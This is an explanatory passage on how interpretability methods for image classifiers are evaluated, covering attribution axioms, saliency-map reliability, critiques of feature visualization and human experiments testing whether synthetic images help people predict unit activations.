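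The third step holds only if the reasons people see are the ones the system used. A plausible but unfaithful picture could reassure them about a gap that still exists. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, which doesn't require the explanation to be faithful.

### Three levels of evaluation for one picture

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation uses real people doing a real task, and human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task. Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a formal proxy measure.

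For an application-grounded test, suppose a sports shop wants to sort photographs of its stock, and its engineers may add 200 training photographs of their choice to improve the classifier. One group sees the optimized picture. Another reads a short note by a colleague who has studied the network, because Doshi-Velez and Kim consider explanations written by people an important baseline. A third group gets no explanation. The score is each retrained classifier's error on new photographs of dumbbells on shelves. If the first group does best, the picture was useful, whether or not the engineers found it attractive. The result might not hold for another shop or network.

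In a human-grounded test, crowd workers could look at the picture and then predict which of two photographs, one of a dumbbell on a rack and one of a bare arm, gets the higher "dumbbell" score. Comparing their predictions with those of workers who have not seen the picture would show whether it helped. Alternatively, workers could look at a photograph of a dumbbell that the network failed to recognize and say what change to the photograph would correct the mistake. Someone who has learned from the picture might suggest adding an arm.

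Doshi-Velez and Kim also list a simpler experiment in which people see two explanations and choose the better one. Many viewers would probably choose a picture of a dumbbell alone over one that includes an arm. The experiment would quantify plausibility, so it would only be a more careful version of knowing a good explanation when one sees it.

A formal proxy could be a second network's confidence in labeling the picture "dumbbell". A computer could calculate this quickly for all 1,000 classes, but the second network may have learned from the same photographs of weightlifters. Another proxy is how much the unit's activation falls when someone erases the arm. That comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but it doesn't measure whether people understand the picture. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend proxies mainly where experiments with people have already validated the type of model or measure.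 They also accept proxies when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued that the evaluation should match the claim. A researcher who says that a picture helps engineers should test it with engineers, while a claim about people's general understanding needs only a simplified task.

### Axioms instead of scores

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) distrusted scores based on altering the image, such as those Samek and colleagues had introduced, because the altered images may be unnatural. Later critics of perturbation tests made the same point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan also distrusted scores based on boxes around objects, because the surroundings can matter. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for example, their own method also marked pixels on the leaf.

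An attribution method gives each input feature a share of the change in a network's output between a baseline, such as a black image, and the actual input. In "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between the effects of altering the data, a faulty network and a faulty attribution method. They therefore listed axioms, or properties that every attribution method should have.

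Two of the axioms are fundamental to their argument. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. Implementation invariance requires that two networks receive identical attributions if they give the same output for every input, even if their implementations differ.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity. Consider a network with one input:

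f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

A function can rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stay flat. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, its output changes by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so x gets no credit.

A slightly larger network is a counterexample for the deconvnet and guided backpropagation:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

With x₁ fixed at 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. Both methods still assign x₂ zero importance because they discard the negative signal at its rectifier. Anyone can verify this small example without relying on a viewer's taste, and it proves that these methods can leave out evidence against a class.

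Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues designed to satisfy their axioms, adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the two-input network, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 1), the output stays at zero for the first half of the line. In the second half the gradient is (1, −1), so the average gradient over the whole line is (0.5, −0.5). The shares are therefore 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for x₁ and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 for x₂. They add up to 1, the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

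The axioms still leave room for judgement. When the input to the function min(x₁, x₂) moves from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients credits the whole change in output to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from economics and satisfies the same axioms, credits half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that a strict enough set of axioms can leave only one method, but people still have to choose the axioms.

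Sundararajan and colleagues also relied on visual judgement in their own experiments. They printed their maps beside maps of the gradient multiplied by the image, and wrote that theirs better reflected the distinctive features of each photograph. The axioms do not guarantee this result, and they do not prevent a viewer from misreading a map, as Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test showed when the bird stayed visible.

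Sundararajan and colleagues explicitly separated attribution from work on what individual neurons compute, so their axioms do not cover optimized images. One axiom requires zero attribution for any feature on which the output does not depend. A natural counterpart for optimized images would require regions that do not affect the unit to stay blank. The squared-norm penalty of Simonyan and colleagues would satisfy this requirement because it drives irrelevant pixels to zero. A generator that draws grass under every lawn mower, whether or not the unit responds to grass, would violate it even if the image looked natural.

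### A constant added to the input

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker, Erhan, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed another axiom, input invariance, which requires that an explanation stay the same when the data is transformed in a way that doesn't affect the model. The paper concentrated on saliency methods applied to images and did not test optimized images.

Their construction adds the same vector m to every image and changes the constant b in each first-layer unit to compensate:

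b₂ = b₁ − w · m

For example, suppose a unit computes 4x₁ − 3x₂, with no constant. An image with a white left pixel and a black right pixel, written as (1, 0), gives an activation of 4. If black is instead encoded as −1 and white as 0, the same image becomes (0, −1), so the shift m is (−1, −1). The new constant is 0 − (−4 + 3) = 1, and the activation is still 0 + 3 + 1 = 4.

The gradient is (4, −3) under both codings, but multiplying it by the input gives (4, 0) under the old coding and (0, 3) under the new one. An arbitrary choice about how to represent brightness has moved all the credit from the white pixel to the black one.

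Kindermans and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using a fully connected network with 98.3 per cent accuracy. The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet, another method for isolating input patterns, gave identical maps before and after a uniform shift of −1. The methods that divide up the output among the pixels had mixed results. The researchers also tried a shift in the shape of a cat, with these results:

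| Method | Uniform shift | Cat-shaped shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Map changed | Map changed |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Map changed | Map changed |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same map | Map changed |
| LRP | Map changed | Map changed |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

To make the cat appear, they chose the map ŝ they wanted and solved for the shift that would make gradient-times-input produce it for one particular digit:

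m = ŝ / (∂f/∂x) − x

In the two-pixel example, setting (0, 3) as the target map gives the shift (−1, −1). Kindermans and colleagues limited each pixel's shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The resulting maps showed a cat as part of the explanation for a digit. PatternAttribution, which some of the same researchers had developed, was unaffected because its reference depends on how the data vary, which adding a constant does not change.

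A defender of integrated gradients could reply that the zero baseline means something different in each coding. Zero is a black image in the original digits and an entirely white one after the uniform shift. One map therefore compares the digit with black and the other compares it with white, so both can be correct. This reply accounts for the uniform shift, but the defender must still concede that a reader who sees only the map doesn't know which comparison it shows. Kindermans and colleagues also stressed how much the choice of baseline matters.

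Passing the test proposed by Kindermans and colleagues is only a minimum requirement. Guided backpropagation passed, although Mahendran and Vedaldi had found that its pictures barely depend on the chosen unit. Kindermans and colleagues also noted that visual inspection works well in one case, because anyone would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit. They worried more about sound and language, where people cannot easily see that a map is absurd.

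### Interpretation before the viewer

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, made the argument aimed most directly at optimized images. People need to see a network in some form to understand it intuitively, but its internal states have far too many dimensions to see, so researchers must reduce them to two or three. For activation maximization, they must also add regularization, because the unregularized result is usually noise. Offert called both steps "pre-interpretation", since they express the network in human terms before anyone views the result.

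Regularization supports Offert's argument better than dimensionality reduction does. A map that reduces thousands of activations to two dimensions must discard most of the distances between them, but an optimized image has as many pixels as the network's real inputs. Mahendran and Vedaldi used regularization to search only among natural-looking images, so they decided in advance that the result would resemble a photograph.

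Offert went further and doubted whether human concepts can describe internal states at all. He relied partly on the claim by Szegedy and colleagues that random directions are as meaningful as single units. Network Dissection had already provided measurements against that claim, which weakens this part of his argument.

Offert's main example was a project by Gabriel Goh, who used the generator of Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues to visualize a Yahoo classifier that detects pornography. The "least pornographic" images showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery. Goh suspected that the training data had included such landscapes as examples of safe pictures. Offert concluded that the developers had turned the absence of pornography into a specific idea of what a safe picture looks like. This would be useful to know about a model whose training data were not public. But the generator had also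 learned from photographs and may have contributed some of the scenery. Testing the classifier on real landscapes and on equally harmless office photographs would help separate the two explanations.

Offert advised against representing an internal state with one image and suggested using many. Many images would help where a unit responds to several things. They would do less to address his objection to regularization, because images made with the same prior are all influenced by it.

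### Keeping the pictures and explaining the prior

In *Feature Visualization* (November 2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who made optimized images themselves, agreed with much of this criticism. They arranged earlier methods on a spectrum of regularization. With none, the search finds something close to an adversarial example, and with the strongest possible, it can only return photographs from the dataset. Stronger priors give more realistic images, closer to the network's ordinary use, but are more likely to add misleading correlations. Olah and colleagues warned, as Nguyen and colleagues later did, that a learned prior can make it unclear where a feature comes from.

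They also noted that the result depends on whether a researcher takes the gradient steps in terms of spatial frequencies or pixels. This choice changes which local maxima of the activation the search is likely to reach, though not which images are local maxima. Two researchers could therefore use the same network and penalties and get different pictures.

"Feature Visualization" (2017) continued to optimize images because photographs contain many things that merely occur together, and optimization can help separate what causes a unit to respond from what usually accompanies it. In one example, an optimized image showed two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Generating several images at once, with a penalty for similarity between them, produced some with no eyes and one with upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs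 broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

This procedure partly does what Lipton asked for. Olah and colleagues formed a hypothesis from the first picture, replaced it when further pictures contradicted it, and tested the new one on photographs. But they did not report how often the new hypothesis predicted the unit's response, and the term that forces images to differ can introduce unrelated features. They gave eyes as an example.

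They also disclosed that they preferred raw class scores to probabilities because the resulting images looked better, and that they had hand-picked their pictures of random directions. In their experience, random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than single units. Readers can take disclosed choices into account, but they can't tell from disclosure alone how much a particular choice changed the picture.

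### Costs, proxies and exploration

Experiments with people are expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a table with a row for every real task and a column for every method, where each cell records how well the method helped people with the task. Filling a table of ten tasks and ten methods would take 3,000 hours of expert time if each cell needed 30 experts for an hour each. They acknowledged the expense and the need for ethical approval, and hoped that simplified tasks could answer some of the same questions more cheaply.

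Proxies are easy to use, but researchers can exploit their flaws, even unintentionally. If researchers judged pictures by a second network's confidence, gradient ascent through that network could produce an unrecognizable image with a nearly perfect score, much as Nguyen and colleagues had done with AlexNet. The incompleteness argument also applies to proxies. People want explanations partly because they cannot write down everything they require of a system. A formula for a good explanation is likely to be incomplete too, and its omissions matter more as researchers optimize it harder.

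A stronger objection is that researchers need to explore, which is similar to a point Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had made when they defended subjective judgement. Another essay titled *Feature Visualization*, published undated on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems, compares the practice with exploratory data analysis. The optimizer adjusts pixels to raise an activation, while researchers adjust the optimizer until the images become more intelligible. The essay describes this as a necessary first step when nobody yet has clear hypotheses.

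Psychologists testing a hypothesis specify their analysis before they look at the results, because someone who tries enough analyses will eventually find a pattern. According to the essay, images that people have tuned for intelligibility cannot, for the same reason, confirm that a network's units are intelligible. It adds that nobody has shown that the high-frequency patterns researchers remove are absent from natural images or irrelevant to classification.

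These arguments still allow exploratory work. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted the use of proxies to evaluate immature methods, and neither they nor Lipton objected to publishing a picture as a source of ideas. The dispute is mainly about what researchers may claim in a caption. For example, they need much less evidence to write that a picture suggests a unit responds to fur than to write that the unit is a fur detector.

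### From intuition to falsifiable hypotheses

By 2020, researchers had several years of failures to examine. Leavitt and Morcos credited Lipton, and Doshi-Velez and Kim, with earlier calls for rigour, but focused on research practice instead of definitions. They thought the field relied too much on intuition, partly because an evocative picture can make people feel they understand something whether or not the picture is faithful. They advised that "one's skepticism should be proportional to the feeling of intuitiveness".

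One of their examples, taken from Ferenc Huszár, shows how a correct optimum can mislead. A hypothetical unit responds to digit-sized images of random noise, in which each of the 784 pixels varies independently around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all such images lie at a distance of about √784 = 28 from the plain grey image, yet the grey image has the highest probability density. A method that looks for the unit's optimal input may therefore return a grey square, which looks nothing like the static the unit normally responds to, even though no setting is wrong and no prior has interfered.

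Leavitt and Morcos also questioned whether a unit with a clear meaning must matter to the network. They cited experiments in which removing highly class-selective units, those whose responses differ strongly between classes, hurt accuracy on new images no more than removing less selective ones. Removal is an imperfect test because the network learned to work with those units present, so in a separate study they discouraged selectivity during training. The networks largely didn't need it, and some performed better. These results concern selectivity for whole classes, so units that respond to wheels or fur could still be important.

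They showed what they wanted instead by improving a hypothesis in stages. The claim that "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to disprove. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since they could exist without doing anything useful. A stronger version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and that removing the more selective ones will lower it more. This version also includes a competing hypothesis, that the network represents curves across many neurons, in which case removing the corresponding combination should do more damage than removing single neurons. An optimized picture of curves could inspire the stronger hypothesis, but testing it wouldn't require looking at the picture again.

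### Later assessments

The confusion over terms that Lipton described persisted in 2021. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by specialists, complained that papers used "explainability" to mean interpretability and vice versa, which made the literature difficult to follow "even for us". *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) offers a philosophical reading of Lipton, in which people construct interpretability for their own purposes rather than discover it as an independent reality. If that is right, a single measure of interpretability may be impossible, because an engineer and a patient have different purposes. Faithfulness would still not depend on purpose, because whether an arm raises the "dumbbell" score has the same answer for both of them.

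Some researchers now run the kind of check these critics asked for, such as the 2025 randomization test of the image classifier HiT, but the field still has no agreed measure of faithfulness.

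## Experiments on whether recognizable pictures help people predict a network

Researchers had published optimized images for eleven years before anyone measured whether they help people predict what a hidden unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, believed they were the first to test this. They borrowed their method from psychophysics, which studies perception by having people make many simple choices.

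### Choosing between two photographs

In the forced-choice task, a participant sees pictures that strongly excite a unit on one side of a screen and pictures that excite it least on the other. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from the very top of the unit's range of activations and one from the very bottom, and the participant says which excites the unit more. Someone who learns nothing from the pictures will be right half the time, however clear the pictures look. Doshi-Velez and Kim had included this kind of prediction among their simplified tasks for people.

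Borowski and colleagues used channels of GoogLeNet. The pictures at the sides were either synthetic images, made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method, or real photographs that strongly or weakly excited the channel. Borowski's team had intended the photographs only as a simple baseline. Ten people who knew convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. Another 23 people, 10 of them experts, took part in the second, which covered 80 channels.

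| Pictures shown for each channel | Participants | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest only, second experiment | 23 | 64% | 73% |

Participants in the first experiment scored close to chance without pictures, so the synthetic images helped. Photographs helped more. With them, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

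Many papers print a single synthetic image for each unit, as in the last row of the table. If a participant either knows the answer or guesses, and knows it in a share k of the trials, the share of correct answers is

p = k + (1 − k)/2

An accuracy of 64 per cent then means that the participant knew the answer in 28 per cent of trials, compared with 46 per cent for a single photograph. Real participants may have partial knowledge, so these figures are rough.

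Borowski and colleagues acknowledged that photographs may have an unfair advantage in their comparison because the task is also about photographs, but they argued that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That answers anyone who uses synthetic images to explain how a network classifies photographs well. But the experiment cannot show how useful synthetic images are for predicting a network's response to other inputs. For example, a synthetic image that correctly showed a unit's response to fine static might not help anyone choose between two photographs.

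Photographs may also let people answer correctly for the wrong reason. After seeing nine photographs of birds on branches, for example, a participant can choose a tenth without knowing whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. High accuracy with photographs therefore shows that people can predict the unit's response to typical scenes, but not that they know what causes it.

The first experiment also compared hand-picked channels, like those earlier researchers had used as examples, with randomly chosen ones. Olah and colleagues or Borowski and colleagues had picked nine of the channels for being easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on these than on the randomly chosen channels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Borowski and colleagues concluded that hand-picking is a minor problem. However, with ten participants and nine hand-picked channels,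 the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Participants also rated how well the synthetic images explained a set of photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was about neutral, but individual ratings for the same channel differed widely. Experience with networks did not significantly affect accuracy in the main task. When Borowski and colleagues later reviewed the trials, they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

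### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues had defended optimized images because they can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim with a different choice task. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square filled with the average colour of the area it covered. They placed the square where it lowered the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

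If a synthetic image shows that a unit responds to a dog's eye, a participant should choose the copy in which the eye is visible. Photographs of whole dogs should help less, because they show eyes, ears and noses together. The experiment used GoogLeNet again, with one unit for each combination of nine layers and two types of channel. A total of 323 crowd workers took part, and the analysis included 50 in each of five groups.

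| Pictures shown for each unit | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred outside the important area | 66–67% |
| No pictures | 60% |

Only the group without pictures differed significantly from the others. Synthetic images helped, but no more than photographs did, so the experiment found no sign of the advantage that Olah and colleagues had expected. The two lead researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness among the workers is unlikely to explain the low scores.

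The group without pictures scored above 50 per cent because people can guess which part of a photograph matters. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is least hidden would have been right about 63 per cent of the time. So would always choosing the copy whose square covers the area with less contrast, such as a patch of sky. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation in a way that allows for such guesses:

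usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Participants shown the synthetic images scored 67 per cent, 7 points more than the comparison group's 60 per cent. Without the comparison group, a reader might have compared the 67 per cent with chance, which is 50 per cent, and credited the images with a 17-point improvement.

The experiment's squares of 90 by 90 pixels often cover more than one feature, so they may be too large to show whether participants know that a unit responds to an eye rather than a face. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that participants tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the unit, and in some trials the effects were similar. But these difficulties applied to every group, and synthetic images should still have had some advantage if they isolate causes better than photographs do.

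### Newer networks and harder photographs

The first two studies tested only GoogLeNet, the network on which researchers had mostly developed and tuned their visualization methods. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the original forced-choice task with nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images collected from the web. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of the responses passed all the quality checks.

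The researchers had to choose optimization settings for each network without favouring any. Instead of choosing by eye, they stopped each optimization when the activation reached a set level relative to the unit's usual range, so the synthetic images excited their units to a comparable degree. Yosinski and colleagues' random search had not controlled for this. The researchers also used an automatic search to decide how strongly to make the images for a unit differ from one another. They made no synthetic images for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, because they knew of no generally accepted method.

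Participants shown photographs answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and two of them, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower. Photographs were more useful than synthetic images for every network tested with both. Participants' accuracy with synthetic images tended to be lower for networks that classified images more accurately.

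Synthetic images helped people predict one network, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, more than most of the others. This fits the explanation that in ordinary networks the optimizer can move in many directions that raise the activation without producing anything a person recognizes. Even for this network, photographs helped much more.

These results and Network Dissection's finding that a deep ResNet had the most concept detectors can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. A unit could match the label "water" well enough to count as a detector even if its top photographs confuse a viewer.

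The strongest evidence against synthetic images came from a slightly harder version of the task. For two of the networks, the researchers took the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, and chose weakly activating photographs that were also less extreme. The pictures at the sides stayed the same. Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Knowing what activates a unit most did little to help people predict its response to photographs that activate it somewhat less.

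Later work found a flaw in the task. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that participants could find the right answer by elimination. If one of the two new photographs resembles those that activate the unit least, a participant can reject it without understanding what the unit responds to. To test this, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the exact middle of the unit's ranking, which contain little or no information about it. Participants should then have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 for a vision transformer.

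The benefit of elimination differs from one network to another, which affects comparisons between them. The 2023 study reported 83 per cent for the ResNet and 80 per cent for the transformer. The order reverses when the scores are measured from the guessing baselines that Colin and colleagues found, with the ResNet 23 points ahead of its baseline and the transformer about 26.

The flaw weakens the finding that photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did, but to a lesser degree. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, some participants saw only one strongly activating picture per trial, so they had no weakly activating example to compare with the weakly activating photograph. Photographs still led by 9 points. The lead was 19 points when participants also saw weakly activating pictures and had nine examples of each kind, and elimination may account for part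 of the increase.

### What the strongest response leaves out

A person can fail these tasks because the picture is hard to read or because it doesn't contain the information needed. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) examined the second possibility without human participants. It compared how GoogLeNet processes synthetic images and photographs on the way to the same output unit.

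If a synthetic image for the "cat" unit explains how the network recognizes cats, the researchers argued, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats. They recorded all the activations in a layer for two images and calculated the rank correlation between them. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs consisting of a photograph and a synthetic image for its class. Then they rescaled the results:

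similarity = (r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

A score of 1 means that the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as closely as those photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. For example, if the three correlations in the formula are, in order, 0.23, 0.20 and 0.50, the score is 0.03/0.30, or 0.1.

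The similarity was close to zero through roughly the first two-thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a synthetic cat had about as much in common with a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza did. Geirhos and colleagues accepted that a good synthetic image might differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges, but they thought the difference was harder to justify in the middle layers, which supposedly respond to parts of objects.

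Like the randomization tests for saliency maps on which it is modeled, the check can only reveal failures. A synthetic image could show a real cause of a unit's response in isolation, such as fur without an animal, and still produce activations unlike those of any photograph. The low similarity is therefore strong evidence against using such an image to explain how the network processes photographs of cats, but weaker evidence against the claim that the unit responds to what the image shows.

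Geirhos and colleagues also proved what even a perfect picture can guarantee. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image, with every pixel between 0 and 1, into an activation. A perfect visualization reveals the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both activations. The user then has to predict f(x) for some other image x. Always predicting the midpoint between the two activations requires no study of the images at all, and its error is never larger than

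(f_max − f_min)/2

The theorem shows that a user who knows only that f comes from a neural network cannot guarantee an error smaller than half the range. For any prediction method, another function of the same kind has exactly the same visualization and makes the method wrong by at least that much for some image. A second theorem shows that the user cannot even reliably tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

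Two units with two pixels each are enough to show the problem:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 + x₁ − 6x₂

g(x₁, x₂) = −2 + 6x₁ − x₂

Units f and g both reach their maximum of 4 when the left pixel is white and the right one black, and their minimum of −3 when the colours are reversed, so their pictures are identical. But for an entirely black image, f gives 3 and g gives −2, so one unit is near its maximum and the other near its minimum. Erhan and colleagues' method, which fixes the overall size of the image instead of the range of each pixel, would have distinguished these two units. It would not remove the problem for deeper units, whose response can change in complicated ways between the extremes.

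| What the user already knows about the unit | Can the two images guarantee useful predictions? |
|---|---|
| It belongs to some neural network | No |
| Its activation never falls as any pixel gets brighter | No |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | No |
| Its activation changes slowly, at a known maximum rate | Only whether it is nearer the maximum or minimum, if the rate is low enough |
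| It is a weighted sum of a single input, plus a constant | Yes |
| Its activation is the same for every image | Yes |

The theorem formalizes the objection of the anonymous NIPS reviewer who wanted to know how a grasshopper's neuron responds over a range of sounds. But it concerns only what can be guaranteed, so some units' pictures may still be informative. Participants in the forced-choice studies did better than chance, so trained networks evidently contain many such units. The near-chance results with harder photographs suggest that the gap between the extremes is also a problem in practice.

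The theorem also assumes that the user has only two images, whereas Olah and colleagues recommended several different ones along with photographs. More examples give the user more information, but a finite set of strongly activating images still doesn't determine what happens in the middle of the range. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using synthetic images to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other methods. They also showed that someone who can modify a network can make its synthetic images misleading while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost unchanged.

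### New priors and the naming of pictures

People who develop visualization methods can reply that these studies tested an old method. Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced a new prior called MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). It uses the fact that any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Each wave has a magnitude, which is how strong it is, and a phase, which determines where its bright and dark bands lie. MACO sets the magnitudes r to those of a typical photograph and changes only the phases φ:

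φ* = arg max a(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The optimizer can't fill the picture with fine detail because the total amount of fine detail is fixed. Unlike blurring, this method can keep sharp edges. The assumption is that a unit's preferred pattern has the same balance of coarse and fine detail as an ordinary photograph. A unit that responds to strong, fine static would break this assumption, and MACO could not draw its preferred image.

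Fel and colleagues tested MACO with people, using the same kind of covered photographs as the 2021 study. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that 174 participants saw one of several types of synthetic image or, in a control group, none. The type of image and the network both made a significant difference to how often participants chose correctly. The odds of a correct choice were about 1.6 times as high for a ResNet-50, and about 1.4 times as high for VGG-16, as for a vision transformer.

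This experiment is a better test of a prior than a row of example images, because the correct answers depend on what the network does when part of a photograph is removed. However, all the units came from the output layer. A participant who recognizes a goldfish in the synthetic image can choose the photograph in which the goldfish is visible and will often be right, so recognizability can directly improve predictions for output units. Hidden units have no class names, so recognizing an object in a hidden unit's picture may help much less.

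Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, gave up maximizing the activation altogether. They look for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs. For each channel, the program sorts the activations at all positions in the synthetic image and compares them with the sorted activations from the photographs. Suppose that a channel responds to eyes and has activations of 9, 8, 7 and 6 at four positions in a picture full of eyes, but usually 8, 1, 0 and 0 in a photograph. The average squared difference is

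(1² + 7² + 7² + 6²)/4 = 33.75

and the optimizer can reduce it by removing three of the eyes. Maximizing the activation would have encouraged it to add more. VITAL can therefore prevent the repeated fragments that had troubled earlier methods.

The reference photographs strongly influence the image VITAL produces. For an output unit, they are randomly selected from the unit's class. The basic version of the method does not use the unit's own activation, so the image depends on how the earlier layers respond to those photographs. If arms had no effect on the "dumbbell" unit, but most of the photographs showed arms and the earlier layers responded to them, VITAL's image would still tend to include arms.

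Görgün and colleagues dealt with part of this problem for hidden units. They pointed out that grass may activate some channels whenever a bird is present, even though a unit that detects beaks does not use those channels. Before matching the distributions, they therefore multiplied each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit, calculated with layer-wise relevance propagation. This should remove the grass if the relevance scores are right. It is a more direct attempt at faithfulness than smoothing the image because it is based on what the unit itself depends on.

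VITAL should also do well on the similarity check that Geirhos and colleagues proposed, because it is designed to make the activations in earlier layers resemble those of photographs. That would be an improvement for anyone who wants to explain how the network processes photographs. But a good score on a check so close to what VITAL optimizes would be weak evidence that people can use its images, so the method also needs a separate test.

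Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to match synthetic images to words, match them to reference photographs, and name what they saw in their own words. The researchers reported that people understood VITAL's images better than those of earlier methods. The study uses other people's answers instead of the opinion of the method's inventors. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had considered this kind of trial impossible to do rigorously.

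These tasks measure whether people can recognize what an image shows, which is evidence that the image is plausible. Matching an image to reference photographs is also an easy test for a method that used such photographs to make the image. None of the tasks requires participants to predict an activation.

A high score for naming justifies only the claim that the picture is recognizable. The two hypothetical units, for example, have the same picture of a school bus, but only one also responds to stripes alone. Every participant could correctly name the picture "school bus" for both units. Asking them whether a roll of hazard tape or a white bus excites each unit more would reveal that they had not learned the difference from the picture.

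### Replacing the participants with a program

Experiments with people are too slow to cover a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. They published their data so that others could develop automatic measures. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used a computer model to repeat the forced-choice experiments. It placed photographs at the sides of the screen because people had consistently done worse with synthetic images.

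Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel took this approach much further in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). Their program uses DreamSim, an image comparison tool that its developers had adjusted to agree with human judgements of similarity. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the two new photographs, where q⁺ is the correct answer, and let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating pictures. If s is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of pictures, the program calculates

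Δ = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

and converts Δ into the probability of a correct choice. If the four similarities are 0.7, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, Δ is 0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5. The positive result means that the program would choose correctly. The score for a unit is the average probability over 20 such trials.

These scores correlated with the human results at 0.80 for individual units. A perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82, because each human score was based on around 30 answers and so included some random variation. The researchers then used the program to select the untested units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 that it predicted would be easiest and hardest. In a new experiment with 236 people, accuracy was highest for the units predicted to be easy and lowest for those predicted to be hard. This is much stronger evidence than agreement with old data, because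 the predictions were made before the experiment.

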